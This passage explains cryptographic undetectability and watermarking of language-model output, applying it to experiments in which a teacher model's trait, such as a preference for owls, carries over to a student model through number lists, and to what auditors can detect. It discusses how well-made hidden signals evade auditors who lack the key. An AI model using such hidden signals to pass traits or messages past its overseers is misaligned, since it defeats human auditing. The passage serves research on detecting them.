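The sequence's structure is hidden only from testers with limited computing power. A 128-bit key allows at most 2<sup>128</sup> different outputs, a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible sequences of a million bits. A tester with unlimited computing power could try every key and see whether any produced the sequence. At a billion billion keys per second, this would take about 10 trillion years.

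Christ, Gunn and Zamir applied the same idea to language models in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). A watermark is a hidden mark that lets someone with the key recognise a model's output. They proved that a watermark can be undetectable without the key, even to a tester who can choose the prompts and request many answers. The proof compares watermarked output with ordinary output from the same model, so neither perfectly matched control data nor knowledge of the model's exact probabilities would expose the watermark.

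The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The key must also stay secret, and a particular generator may be weaker than its designers believed. The model's answers need enough randomness to carry the mark, so a model that always gives the same answer to a request cannot carry it.

The guarantee that no feasible test can detect a watermark also limits what an undetectable signal can teach a student model. Training a student on a file and asking for its favourite animal is itself a feasible test, so if no such test could tell the file from ordinary lists, the student would name owls no more often than a control student. A file that reliably gives a student a trait is therefore detectable, at least in principle, by someone who can train that student and knows what to ask. An auditor who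 lacks access to the student, or who asks about animals when the trait concerns a politician, could still miss it.

Most of the experiments described here involve accidental traces rather than deliberate hiding. A teacher model's preference for owls changes its number probabilities as a side effect, and those changes may be detectable. Kim and Choi detected most of their prompted Qwen teachers by counting single characters. An auditor whose test misses an accidental trace may still find it with more data, better features or a closer control, but none of these would reveal a well-made cryptographic watermark without the key.
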